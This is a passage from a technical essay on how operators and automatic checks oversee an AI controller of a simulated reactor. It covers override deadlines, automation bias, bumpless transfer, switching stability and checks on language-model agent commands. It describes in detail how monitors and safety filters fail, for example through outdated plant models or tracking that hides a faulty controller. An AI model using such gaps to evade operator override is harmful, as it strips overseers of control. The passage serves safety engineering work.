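Some researchers who consider the whole system still want to decide explicitly who does what. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that dividing the work should be an explicit, early stage of design, based on evidence and involving all stakeholders. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) also keeps allocation but argues that it should cover trust, ethics and cooperation as well as tasks. Leveson's approach is compatible with both, since an STPA analyst also assigns responsibilities. The approaches differ mostly in whether allocation comes before or after hazard analysis.

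STPA also can't enforce its requirements while the plant is running. It can produce the requirement that r must drop within two minutes, but a filter or switch has to enforce it. Leveson keeps the analysis current by recording its assumptions and watching for changes that break them. One assumption for the reactor would be that the AI controller's training data include warm feed. If the vendor retrained the controller on newer data without warm feed, a check at the update could catch the problem before it affected the reactor. But the plant still needs a rule for whose value of r reaches the loop from minute to minute.

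## Can an operator take over in time?

Whichever rule a plant adopts, an operator with the right to override the AI controller still needs time to do so. The reactor keeps heating while the operator notices the problem, works out the cause and acts. An engineer who knows the plant's equation can calculate the latest moment the operator can start responding.

### The override deadline

Suppose the AI controller moves the actuator directly and holds full heating, u = +2, from x = 0. The temperature follows x(t) = 20(e^(0.1t) - 1), so the reactor leaves the recoverable region, at x = 20, after 6.9 minutes. An operator who needs D minutes to notice, diagnose and apply full cooling must start no later than

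x_start = 40e^(-0.1D) - 20

| Response time D | Latest temperature at which the response can start | Time since the heating began |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (automatic switch) | 19.6 | 6.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 16.2 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 9.6 | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 4.3 | 1.9 minutes |
| 7 minutes | Too late from the start | |

An operator who needs five minutes to take over has to suspect a problem at 4.3 °C above normal, which is still an ordinary temperature for this reactor. Anyone who had entered r = 5 for the batch would expect to see it. The automatic switch can wait until the temperature is far outside the normal range, when there is much less doubt that something is wrong.

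Warm feed lowers the point of no return to 15, and under full heating the reactor reaches it in 4.7 minutes. The same operator is then too late even if they start responding as soon as the AI controller starts.

If the operator misses the deadline, the safety instrumented system still trips the reactor at 25, so the delay alone doesn't cause an accident. But the company can no longer count the operator as a protection layer. The earlier risk calculation used a factor of 5 for the alarm and the operator's response, on the assumption that they prevent four runaways in five, whereas the correct factor for full heating with warm feed is 1.

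Someone who takes over may also have to keep controlling the reactor by hand. If the operator cools in proportion to a reading that is D minutes old, the reactor obeys dx/dt = 0.1x(t) - kx(t - D), where k is the operator's gain. The longest delay that still leaves it stable is

D_max = arctan(ω/0.1)/ω, with ω = √(k² - 0.1²)

For k = 0.3 this gives the 4.4 minutes mentioned earlier. An operator who corrects less strongly can tolerate more delay, but k has to stay above 0.1 to offset the self-heating. As k approaches 0.1, the longest tolerable delay approaches 10 minutes, and no proportional rule works with a longer one. This 10-minute maximum is 1 divided by the 0.1 in the reactor's equation, so a plant that ran away twice as fast would allow only five minutes.

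The task becomes impractical well before the delay reaches ten minutes. With a five-minute delay, the gain must lie between 0.10 and 0.25, so an operator who copied the automatic loop's 0.3 would make the temperature swing more and more widely. With a nine-minute delay, it must lie between 0.100 and 0.117, and nobody adjusts a valve that precisely by hand. In theory, an operator who could work out the present temperature from the old reading and the commands sent since would not face this limit, which is one reason to put predictions on the screen.

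### Bainbridge's ironies

The five minutes are an assumption, and automation itself may make the figure longer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. Automation also removes the daily practice that made the operator good at controlling the plant.

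Operators lose manual skill first, especially what Bainbridge calls "the refinements of gain and timing". When the reactor's readings are two minutes old, a practised operator who responds with a gain of 0.3 will bring the temperature down smoothly. If an operator who is out of practice responds with a gain of 1, the temperature starts to oscillate, because the limit on the delay at that gain is 1.5 minutes. The operator then also has to work out whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

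Operators also need a current picture of the process, including what they expect it to do next. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who is busy with other loops when the reactor alarm sounds has less than seven minutes to build it and respond.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Asking operators to watch more closely is therefore not enough. They need an alarm, but then it is unclear who would notice if the alarm failed. Bainbridge adds that requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

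A good controller can also hide a growing problem. Suppose the reactor's loop has integral action and the feed slowly warms. The loop adds cooling to hold the temperature at x = 0, so the trend on the screen looks normal. But the loop is now using a quarter of the available cooling, and the point of no return has moved from 20 to 15. An operator who watched only the temperature would not notice the change until it was too late to respond.

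Another irony Bainbridge described in 1983 is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then has a person check those decisions as they happen. This applies more strongly to AI than to the computers of her time, because an engineer can at least compare a conventional program's output with its written rules afterwards, but a neural network has no such rules.

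### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor a system. If this loss grows with the amount of automation, a plant manager faces a trade-off, because the AI system that performs best on ordinary days would leave the operator least able to cope when something goes wrong. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that this trade-off exists in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

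Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. It ranked the designs in each study by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine did and how far its role extended from gathering information towards acting. It then correlated those ranks with people's performance, on a scale from -1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to resume the task by hand (-0.34, from nine studies).

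The second correlation, from studies comparing automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions, was much stronger, at -0.90. At most six studies contributed to that figure, so its exact size means little. The distinction is still useful to a designer. On the reactor, a screen that forecasts the temperature only analyses information, so it is safer than one that selects an action by recommending a setpoint.

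However, most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning count only four of the 18 studies that tested anyone other than students. One of those four tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any measure.

Jamieson and Skraaning also tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on how well crews handled failures did not appear.

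Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automated procedure system kept working. For the reactor, the equivalent would be a stuck valve with a working AI controller, not an AI controller that holds full heating for no reason. They also object that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may be too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty did fit the lumberjack effect.

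Another nuclear simulator study comes closer to the case of an AI controller that runs a whole process. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to 50% reactor power, and crews stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that crews had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which crews were in the loop. After process experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses were absent. However, the study was exploratory and varied staffing and displays at the same time.

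The other side also has some support from experienced people. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested expert participants in a realistic simulation with three levels of automation, and report that their results confirm some of the laboratory findings.

On balance, the objection to the 2014 result is good, since students with brief training are a poor guide to how a licensed crew would perform. But the nuclear experiments don't show that crews cope well when the automation itself fails, which is the case that matters for an override. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for complex plants, which seems right. Whatever the answer, the reactor's deadline is the same, and when the feed is warm, even a fully alert operator who needs five minutes will miss it.

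### Alarm floods

The time available to respond starts running when the alarm sounds, but a serious fault usually sets off many alarms. Suppose twelve arrive together, the operator spends half a minute on each in the order listed, and the reactor's alarm is ninth. The operator gets to it after four minutes. That leaves 2.9 of the 6.9 minutes available, which is too little for a five-minute response.

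Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested a remedy on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different kinds of support. In the hardest of three scenarios, a temperature controller failed during an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field was supposed to have repaired the cooling.

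One group saw alarms ranked by importance, and another saw them unranked. During the alarm flood, the group with ranking let the reactor overheat less often (p = 0.034) and kept it under control for longer (p = 0.002). Both groups saw about the same number of alarms, so the benefit seems to have come from knowing which to deal with. Ranking made no significant difference to how quickly participants first switched the cooling to manual, or to their error rates in the two easier scenarios. The comparison involved about thirty statistical tests, so the overheating result is rather weak evidence, though the result for time under control is more convincing.

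Ranking did not solve the problem of attention. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from the same experiment. The supervisor told participants in the flood to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them did. Another participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen; both buttons were blue. Making an override button quick to reach also makes it easy to press by mistake, so the plant's design has to guard against accidental presses.

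### Following or ignoring AI advice

Operators who supervise an AI system can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore advice that would have helped.

The formaldehyde experiment produced mainly the second. Its fourth group had an AI system that recommended actions. Several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, and many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

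Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants with and without AI decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They report that the support improved performance and reduced workload. They are inconsistent about awareness, reporting an increase in the abstract but warning in the introduction that it could fall and that operators could rely too much on the system. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which a support system for abnormal events in nuclear plants cut the decision time of 32 graduate students by 25%. If AI advice cut the reactor operator's whole five minutes by a quarter, the latest starting temperature would rise from 4.3 to 7.5.

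That gain depends on the advice being right. Some of the clearest figures on wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

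A reactor, unlike a mammogram, keeps changing while someone watches it, so an operator will eventually see that a bad forecast was wrong, but this helps only if the error shows in time. An operator who believes a forecast that the temperature will settle at 14 may see nothing wrong until it passes 15, which is already too late if the feed is warm.

Warning people that the AI can be wrong is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In a laboratory classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants without AI help misclassified 4% of a certain kind of sample. Participants given wrong AI recommendations misclassified 35%, and those who were also warned misclassified 32%. In the second phase, the warned group's error rate was 15%, against 24% for the unwarned group, although individuals varied widely. A plant that relied on a warning label would get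 very little protection while the AI was giving bad advice.

### Buying time

Supporters of operator authority can accept all of this and still argue that the plant should give the operator more time. The easiest way is to slow the AI controller down. When the controller jumps to r = 22, the reactor passes the point of no return after 13 minutes. If the software lets r rise by at most 0.5 °C per minute, the reactor takes 45 minutes to reach that point, and the operator can see the setpoint leave its normal range long before the temperature becomes dangerous. However, the same limit means that a legitimate change to r = 8 takes at least 16 minutes.

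A similar cap works on the actuator. If u may rise by only 0.1 per minute, the reactor takes 15 minutes to reach 20, instead of 6.9. The cap should apply only to heating, because the controller may need to cool the reactor at once. Bainbridge recommended more generally that, if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

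Earlier alarms are harder to get right than they sound. An alarm at x = 3 would give the operator 5.5 minutes under full heating, but it would also go off on every batch that runs at r = 5. An alarm on the predicted time to the limit is better. For a constant command u that is driving the temperature up past 20, this time is

10 × ln[(20 + 10u)/(x + 10u)]

With an alarm set at six minutes, full heating from x = 0 would trigger it after less than a minute. The screen could also display the calculated time continuously, so that the operator could compare it with the time a response takes. But the formula assumes that the command will not change, so an AI controller that heated at full power for three minutes to reach x = 8, for the second product, would set off the alarm at every changeover. The display could use the AI controller's plan instead, but then the warning would depend on the component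 it is supposed to guard against.

A related remedy is a display that shows what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits from such displays when the automation controlled individual components, but a further experiment did not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures. Such displays therefore look more promising for an AI controller that moves one valve than for an agent that runs a whole start-up.

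To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is unacceptable. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she suggested teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She gave reasons for these proposals but did not test them in the paper. She also mentioned a plant where operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present, so at least some operators want the practice.

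Drills can also replace the assumed five-minute response time with a measured one. If practice cut the response time to three minutes, the latest starting temperature would rise from 4.3 to 9.6. The same records would show how often override attempts succeed, a probability that *Flip-Team* treats as known in its switching calculations. Only unannounced drills are useful for this, because the results will be too favorable if everyone expects the drill.

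### When an override can protect the plant

The reactor's faults differ widely in how much they leave to a five-minute operator. Feed is normal in this table unless it says otherwise.

| What the AI controller does | Time to the point of no return | Latest start for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves r = 14 in force when the feed turns warm | 2.5 minutes | None |
| Holds full heating with warm feed | 4.7 minutes | None |
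| Holds full heating | 6.9 minutes | x = 4.3, after 1.9 minutes |
| Jumps to r = 22 | 13 minutes | x = 16.6, after 8 minutes |
| Raises r to 22 at 0.5 °C per minute | 45 minutes | x = 17.6, after 40 minutes |

In the first row, the AI controller does nothing. The reactor was already close to the edge, so a modest disturbance left the operator almost no time to take over. A cap on r would have helped, but slowing the controller down would not.

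Bainbridge set a similar threshold. A manual shutdown is usable when the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When a failure takes seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures between these extremes, highly practised responses may give the operator some extra time.

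By that standard, the operator's override can count as protection in the last row, and also in the fourth if an alarm promptly alerts the operator to the new setpoint. Even in those two rows, the company should base this judgment on a measured response time and the worst feed it expects. In the first three rows, an automatic device has to keep the reactor within its limits, whoever has formal authority.

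The operator can still make many slower corrections. Much of what an operator knows and the AI system doesn't, such as which probe the maintenance crew refitted or which product a customer ordered, is available hours before it matters. If the AI controller is running the reactor at x = 8 when the order is for the product made at x = 0, an operator who notices after an hour can still save the rest of the shift's production.

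## Does the handover itself disturb the plant?

An operator who takes over in good time can still lose control of the reactor if the handover abruptly changes the cooling. Suppose the AI controller is holding the temperature at x = 15 with u = -1.5, which exactly offsets the self-heating. The operator rightly decides that 15 is too close to the point of no return and switches to manual to cool the reactor. If the manual station starts at u = 0, the switch removes all the cooling at once. The temperature then follows 15·e^(0.1t), passing the point of no return at 20 after 2.9 minutes and reaching the trip after 5.1. If the operator spends three minutes studying the trends before entering a command, it is too late to prevent the trip.

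If the manual station starts from the AI controller's last command instead, the temperature at first stays where it was, then eventually drifts because the balance is unstable. But even if the reactor is half a degree too warm at the handover, it takes 23 minutes to become 20 degrees too warm.

### Starting from the last command

Engineers call this second arrangement bumpless transfer. The inactive controller tracks the active one's command, so its output already matches when it takes over. Many industrial controllers do this as standard. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a control block that uses the manual command to calculate the internal values that would have produced it.

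The term also has a looser meaning. In *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer*, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that in 99% of its use at his plants, the term also involves the setpoint. When a loop returns to automatic, its setpoint jumps to the measured value, so there is no error to correct. If the operator has cooled the reactor to x = 12 but the recipe calls for 0, the loop will hold it at 12 until someone moves the setpoint.

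A smooth start is also wrong when the AI controller's last command is the problem. The table compares three ways to start a takeover at x = 15.

| AI controller's last command | Manual starts at u = 0 | Manual starts from the last command | Fallback starts with full cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = -1.5, holding steady | Passes 20 after 2.9 minutes | Stays at 15 at first | Cools at 0.5 °C per minute at first |
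| u = +2, full heating | Passes 20 after 2.9 minutes | Passes 20 after 1.3 minutes | Cools at 0.5 °C per minute at first |

A plant could reasonably give the operator two buttons, one for a bumpless takeover and one that hands the reactor to the fallback controller. The second causes a deliberate bump, and it works in both rows without the operator entering a number.

### Integrator windup

Bumps can be worse in the other direction, when an automatic loop takes over from a person, because the loop may have integral action. Suppose the reactor's loop applies u = -0.3x - I, where the accumulated term I grows by 0.01x per minute. The operator switches to manual and holds the reactor at x = 5 for an hour for a special batch. The loop's setpoint is still 0, so the idle loop keeps integrating an error it cannot correct, and I climbs to 3.

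When the operator returns the loop to automatic, the controller outputs u = -4.5 and the plant delivers full cooling. The temperature falls past the target, because the integral term I shrinks only while the reactor is too cold. About 13 minutes later, the reactor is 11 °C below normal. If the loop had been in manual for two hours, the temperature would fall below -20, where even full heating can't warm the reactor again.

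This effect, called integrator windup, also occurs without a handover whenever an actuator reaches its limit. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a cruise control on a hill so steep that the throttle is fully open. The integral term keeps growing until the car is back at the target speed, and the car then overshoots.

The standard cure, called back-calculation, feeds the difference between the command the plant received, u, and the command the loop requested, u_a, back into the accumulated term. For the reactor, with a tracking gain of 1 per minute, this gives

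dI/dt = 0.01x - (u - u_a)

While the operator holds x = 5 with u = -0.5, the idle loop's request now settles at -0.55. The input therefore jumps by only 0.05 when the loop takes back control, and the temperature drifts back to the target without falling below it. The same correction handles windup at a limit and manual control. With it, Åström and Murray's simulated car no longer overshoots.

### What an AI controller has to carry over

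An integrator has one number to correct, but an AI controller may hold estimates of things it can't measure, a record of past readings, a plan it has partly carried out and, in a language-model agent, pages of notes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) treats this memory as part of the system's state, alongside temperatures and pressures. An engineer who checks only the temperature at a handover therefore misses some of what determines how the plant will behave over the next few minutes.

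The AI controller's estimates go wrong if it assumes that the plant received its commands while the operator was in control. Suppose the controller keeps requesting u = -1.5 while the operator applies -2. The reactor cools faster than the controller's model predicts, so the controller infers that a colder feed is cooling the reactor by an extra 0.5 °C per minute. When it regains control, it cools the reactor by 0.5 °C per minute too little until its estimate recovers. Åström and Murray describe the same fault in conventional controllers that estimate hidden variables. The remedy in both cases is to send the estimator the command that actually reached the plant.

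By contrast, an AI controller should discard its old plan when it regains control and make a new one from the current temperature. Suppose it has planned three minutes of full heating, and the operator interrupts after one, warms the reactor by hand to x = 14, and hands it back. If the AI controller resumes the remaining two minutes of heating, the temperature reaches 21.5 and the reactor is lost.

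When control returns to the AI controller, it must also be given the operator's reason for taking over. If a temperature probe reads 7 °C too low, the controller will repeat its mistake unless someone gives it the corrected reading, even if it has a perfect record of every command.

A late command can also cause trouble. An agent that calls outside software may send a request before the override and get the answer after it. The plant therefore has to reject commands from a controller that no longer has authority, rather than rely on the agent to stop sending them.

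### How two stable controllers can make an unstable plant

Even with perfect bumpless transfer, repeated handovers can destabilise a plant that either controller could manage alone. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, studies systems that switch among several sets of equations, and notes that a computer or a human operator may do the choosing. His best-known example, from a later paper, has two variables and two sets of equations:

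A: dx/dt = -x + 10y, dy/dt = -100x - y

B: dx/dt = -x + 100y, dy/dt = -10x - y

In matrix form these are A = [-1, 10; -100, -1] and B = [-1, 100; -10, -1]. Both have eigenvalues of -1 ± 31.6j. Because the real part is negative, every deviation eventually decays to zero under either one.

A and B both spiral inwards, but A's spiral is stretched in the y direction and B's in the x direction. If the system starts at x = 1, y = 0 and A runs until x reaches zero, y becomes about -3.0, because the path moves outwards along A's long axis. If B then runs until y reaches zero, x becomes about -9.1. If the switching continues at every crossing, each quarter-turn triples the distance from the target, and a full turn multiplies it by 82. With A and B swapped, each quarter-turn would shrink the distance to 30% of what it was, so whether the system moves towards or away from the target depends only on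 when the switches happen.

The one-variable reactor can't do this if both controllers use a stabilising proportional rule with the same target, because both always move x towards that target. A real reactor has other variables, such as the temperature of its cooling jacket, and controllers with memory add more variables.

### A minimum average time between switches

Switching is safe if each controller has enough time to undo the harm from the last handover. To make this exact, engineers give each controller a Lyapunov function V, a measure of deviation that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose that V shrinks at a rate of at least λ while its controller is active:

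V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(-λt)

At a handover the measure changes, because the new controller has its own V. Suppose the new value is never more than μ times the old one. After n handovers in a time T,

V(T) ≤ μⁿ·e^(-λT)·V(0)

If the handovers are on average τ minutes apart, n is about T/τ, and the right-hand side becomes e^((ln(μ)/τ - λ)T)·V(0). This shrinks to zero if

τ > ln(μ)/λ

For a plant with μ = 3 and λ = 0.1 per minute, the average time between switches must exceed 1.10/0.1, or about 11 minutes.

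Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), established this result for an average. They allow a fixed number of extra switches, the chatter bound N₀, so that a few quick handovers don't break the rule. (They write the decay rate of V as 2λ₀, so λ = 0.1 here corresponds to λ₀ = 0.05.) Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2025), give a counterexample in which a time between switches that is long enough as a strict minimum is too short as an average. Testing a plant under regular switching patterns doesn't prove it stable either, since *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) concerns systems that pass every such test and can still fail under an irregular pattern.

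The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that switches every five minutes may still be stable. It also assumes that both controllers drive the plant toward the same state. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) covers modes with different resting points, where slow switching guarantees only that the system stays near them. If the operator's setpoint is 0 and the AI controller's is 8, and they swap every 11 minutes, the reactor swings between 0.8 and 7.2 for as long as they continue, which is stable but probably spoils the batch.

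### Numbers for an AI agent

Eslami and Yu apply the condition to an AI agent that switches between two controllers while adjusting them. Adjustment and delay both reduce the decay rate, so a slower or more adaptive agent has to switch less often. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, likewise require a limit on delay and a minimum average time between switches.

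In Eslami and Yu's simulated system, μ is 2.2 and λ is 0.609 per second, which gives a minimum average of 1.30 seconds between switches. By their formula, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises that minimum to 2.2 seconds. Their simulations without delay became unstable when switches averaged roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds apart, close to the prediction. This match is limited support for the formula, because the 0.609 comes from one controller's matrix and leaves out a delayed feedback term in the simulated equation. Including that term with zero delay lowers the slower controller's decay rate to about 0.10 per second.

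They also ran two cases with everything combined. With slow adjustment, a 0.03-second delay and 4 seconds between switches, the system settled. With fast adjustment, a 0.20-second delay and 0.4 seconds between switches, it diverged. But the fast adjustment alone exceeded the whole stability budget, so the comparison reveals little about switching.

The simulations included no human operators, and an operator has no known λ. An operator who cools the reactor by a steady, practised rule resembles a stable controller, but one who overcorrects on old readings doesn't, and then no waiting time is long enough for the guarantee to hold. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may also be hard to establish for a language model. The 11-minute minimum is therefore only as reliable as the values used to calculate it, μ = 3 and λ = 0.1. If μ were 10, the minimum would be 23 minutes.

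### Letting the operator in at once

A strict 11-minute minimum would be dangerous if it also applied to overrides. Suppose the AI controller takes over at x = 10 and immediately applies full heating. The reactor passes x = 20 in 2.9 minutes, and the operator is locked out for another eight minutes. Hespanha and Morse similarly warn that some nonlinear systems can run away completely while a supervisor waits for the minimum time to expire.

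The solution is to restrict switching in only one direction. The operator, or an automatic monitor, may switch from the AI controller to the fallback at any moment, but the AI controller can't return until 22 minutes after it lost control. The fallback can't take over again until the AI controller has returned, so takeovers are also at least 22 minutes apart. The number of switches in T minutes is then at most 2 + T/11. This meets Hespanha and Morse's condition with a chatter bound of 2, without delaying any override.

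The drawback is that the plant runs without the AI controller for 22 minutes after each override, including the mistaken ones. A stable plant can also exceed its limits. Two quick switches can multiply V by as much as 9, and if V measures the squared deviation, a reactor at x = 7 could in the worst case swing to 21. A separate check on the recoverable region is therefore still necessary.

Plants can also reduce the number of handovers. *Predicting Human Behavior in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that fixed rules or thresholds typically trigger handovers from a machine to its operator. It explores training an industrial vacuum cleaner on how people solve its problems, so that it hands over less often. A sensible-looking rule can also cause too many handovers. Eslami and Yu point out that always choosing whichever controller looks best at the moment can itself cause instability, which matters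 for any scheme that decides when to switch based on cost.

### Two controllers correcting one error

Sometimes the handover is incomplete, and both parties keep controlling the plant. Suppose the operator adjusts a second cooling valve by hand but leaves the automatic loop running. The operator and the loop each respond to the same temperature with a gain of 0.3, so their combined gain is 0.6, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 4.4 minutes to 2.4. If the readings are three minutes old, either could control the reactor alone, but together they make the temperature swing by growing amounts.

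A loop with integral action can instead cancel the operator's efforts. If the reactor is at its setpoint of 8 °C and the operator adds 0.5 °C per minute of cooling, the loop gradually reduces its own cooling until the temperature is back at 8 °C. The operator sees no lasting effect and may add more cooling.

China Airlines Flight 140 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after conflicting commands from its pilots and autopilot led to a stall. The pilots were trying to land, but the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning the landing, in which it did not yield to manual control. A later change made the autopilot give way to the pilots.

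The crew's problem was partly mode confusion, which occurs when people act as if a system were in a different mode from the one it is in. When the reactor is at x = 8, an operator who wants to cool it to 1 °C above normal types "1". In automatic, this sets r = 1 and the loop cools the reactor, but in manual it sets u = +1, which is heating, and the reactor passes the point of no return in about five minutes. Bumpless transfer makes this mistake easier to make, because a smooth handover causes no jolt in the temperature to signal the mode change. The screen therefore has to show the change prominently, and separate entry boxes for temperature and heating, each labeled with its unit, would stop one number from having two meanings.

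### Returning control to the AI

Handing control back is rarely urgent, so the conditions for it can be strict. Branicky offers one that depends on the plant's state instead of elapsed time. A controller may return only if its own V is no higher than when it last lost control. If V is the squared deviation and the AI controller lost control at x = 15, it can return at any x between -15 and 15. If it next loses control at 9, the limit tightens to 9. This condition keeps the deviation bounded but doesn't force it to shrink. It also assumes that V never rises while the AI controller is active, and few AI controllers come with a proof of that.

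A gap between the takeover and return thresholds, known as hysteresis, slows the switching without such a proof. Eslami and Yu show that the time between switches is at least the width of the gap divided by the fastest possible rate of change. The Simplex switch hands control to the fallback at x = 18 and returns it to the AI controller at x = 5. The fallback cools the reactor for 20 minutes, and the AI controller then needs at least four minutes to heat it again. Two switches therefore take at least 24 minutes, an average of 12 minutes each, which is just above the minimum of 11.

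But the dwell-time guarantee applies only if both controllers are stable. An AI controller that always commands full heating is not stable, and with these thresholds the reactor would cycle between 5 and 18 every 24 minutes for the rest of the shift. Before returning control to the AI, a plant should therefore require evidence that the cause of the takeover has gone, as well as a low temperature and enough elapsed time.

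Engineers can gather evidence by running the AI controller in the background and comparing its proposals with the commands in force. For example, a plant might require the two to agree within 0.2 °C per minute for ten minutes (these figures are invented). But a controller set up for bumpless transfer tracks the active command by copying it, so it will agree with the operator however bad its own proposals would have been. The comparison therefore has to use what the AI controller would have proposed without tracking, and the plant should align the two commands only at the moment of transfer.

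Agreement at x = 5 is also weak evidence of what the AI controller would do at x = 15, where it went wrong. Before returning control, the operator could replay the readings from the incident, with the probe error corrected, and check whether the AI controller still calls for full heating.

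## Can automatic checks on AI commands be trusted in a real plant?

Replays of past readings and safety filters both rely on a model of the plant, and plants change after engineers have modelled them. Suppose deposits build up on the reactor's cooling surfaces and cut its maximum cooling by 20%, from 2 to 1.6 °C per minute. The point of no return falls from x = 20 to x = 16, because 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. A filter that still uses 20 will let the AI controller take the reactor to temperatures from which no command can bring it back.

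### A filter with an out-of-date model

The barrier function filter from earlier, u ≤ 0.2(20 - x) - 0.1x, should make the temperature settle just below 20 if the AI controller commands full heating from x = 0. In the fouled reactor, the temperature passes 16 after about 9 minutes. The filter is then applying only mild cooling, u = -0.8, because its model still uses the old cooling capacity. At 18.7 the filter requires more cooling than the plant can provide, and the reactor trips after about 27 minutes.

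An engineer might try to catch this by comparing the model's forecasts with the measured temperature. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by Vyas, Gill and colleagues, recommends this kind of runtime monitoring for slow changes such as a setpoint ramp. Monitoring would fail here if the fouling lowers only the maximum cooling and the coolant valve can open further to meet smaller demands. The plant then delivers the cooling the filter requests, and the forecasts match the measurements, until cooling reaches its new maximum after 14 minutes. By then, the reactor has been beyond recovery for five minutes.

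The alternative is to allow for the worst case in advance. Designing for 20% fouling moves the edge to 16, and allowing for warm feed as well moves it to 11. If the probe might also read 7 °C too low, the filter has to keep the reading below 4. The AI controller could then never make the product that needs x = 8, even when nothing is wrong.

The size of real plants is another obstacle. One line of algebra gives the reactor's recoverable region, but a standard simulated distillation column has 82 state variables. A table covering just ten values of each variable would need 10^82 entries, too many to store. Equipment faults multiply the work, because a plant with a failed pump or a stuck valve obeys different equations. Eighteen possible faults, each present or absent, give up to 262,144 combinations. Recent studies of language-model agents therefore check one proposed command at a time, by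 simulating its effect or comparing it with written rules.

### Five ways to check an agent's commands

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares automatic checks on AI commands in a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standby spares, and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant. When monitoring software detects a fault, a language-model agent proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump, changing a setpoint or reducing the feed. The agent can't write to a valve directly or bypass an interlock.

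The five arrangements were:

- **No further check.** The plant carries out any command that has a valid format and lies within the permitted range.
- **Language-model judge.** A second call to the same model reviews the proposal against written criteria.
- **Digital twin.** A simulation runs the proposal 30 minutes ahead. If no proposal restores normal operation, the system uses the best one that improves on doing nothing.
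- **Rules.** Fixed tests check that trusted plant data support the proposal, that it names the hazard, and that the agent has the authority and has followed the procedure.
- **Rules plus simulation.** A proposal that passes the rules must also pass a 30-minute forecast of its effect on safety margins.

The agent could make up to four proposals per decision. If all failed, the plant received no new command unless the digital twin had found a partial remedy.

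Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows the number of stops when an agent acted once per fault, and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

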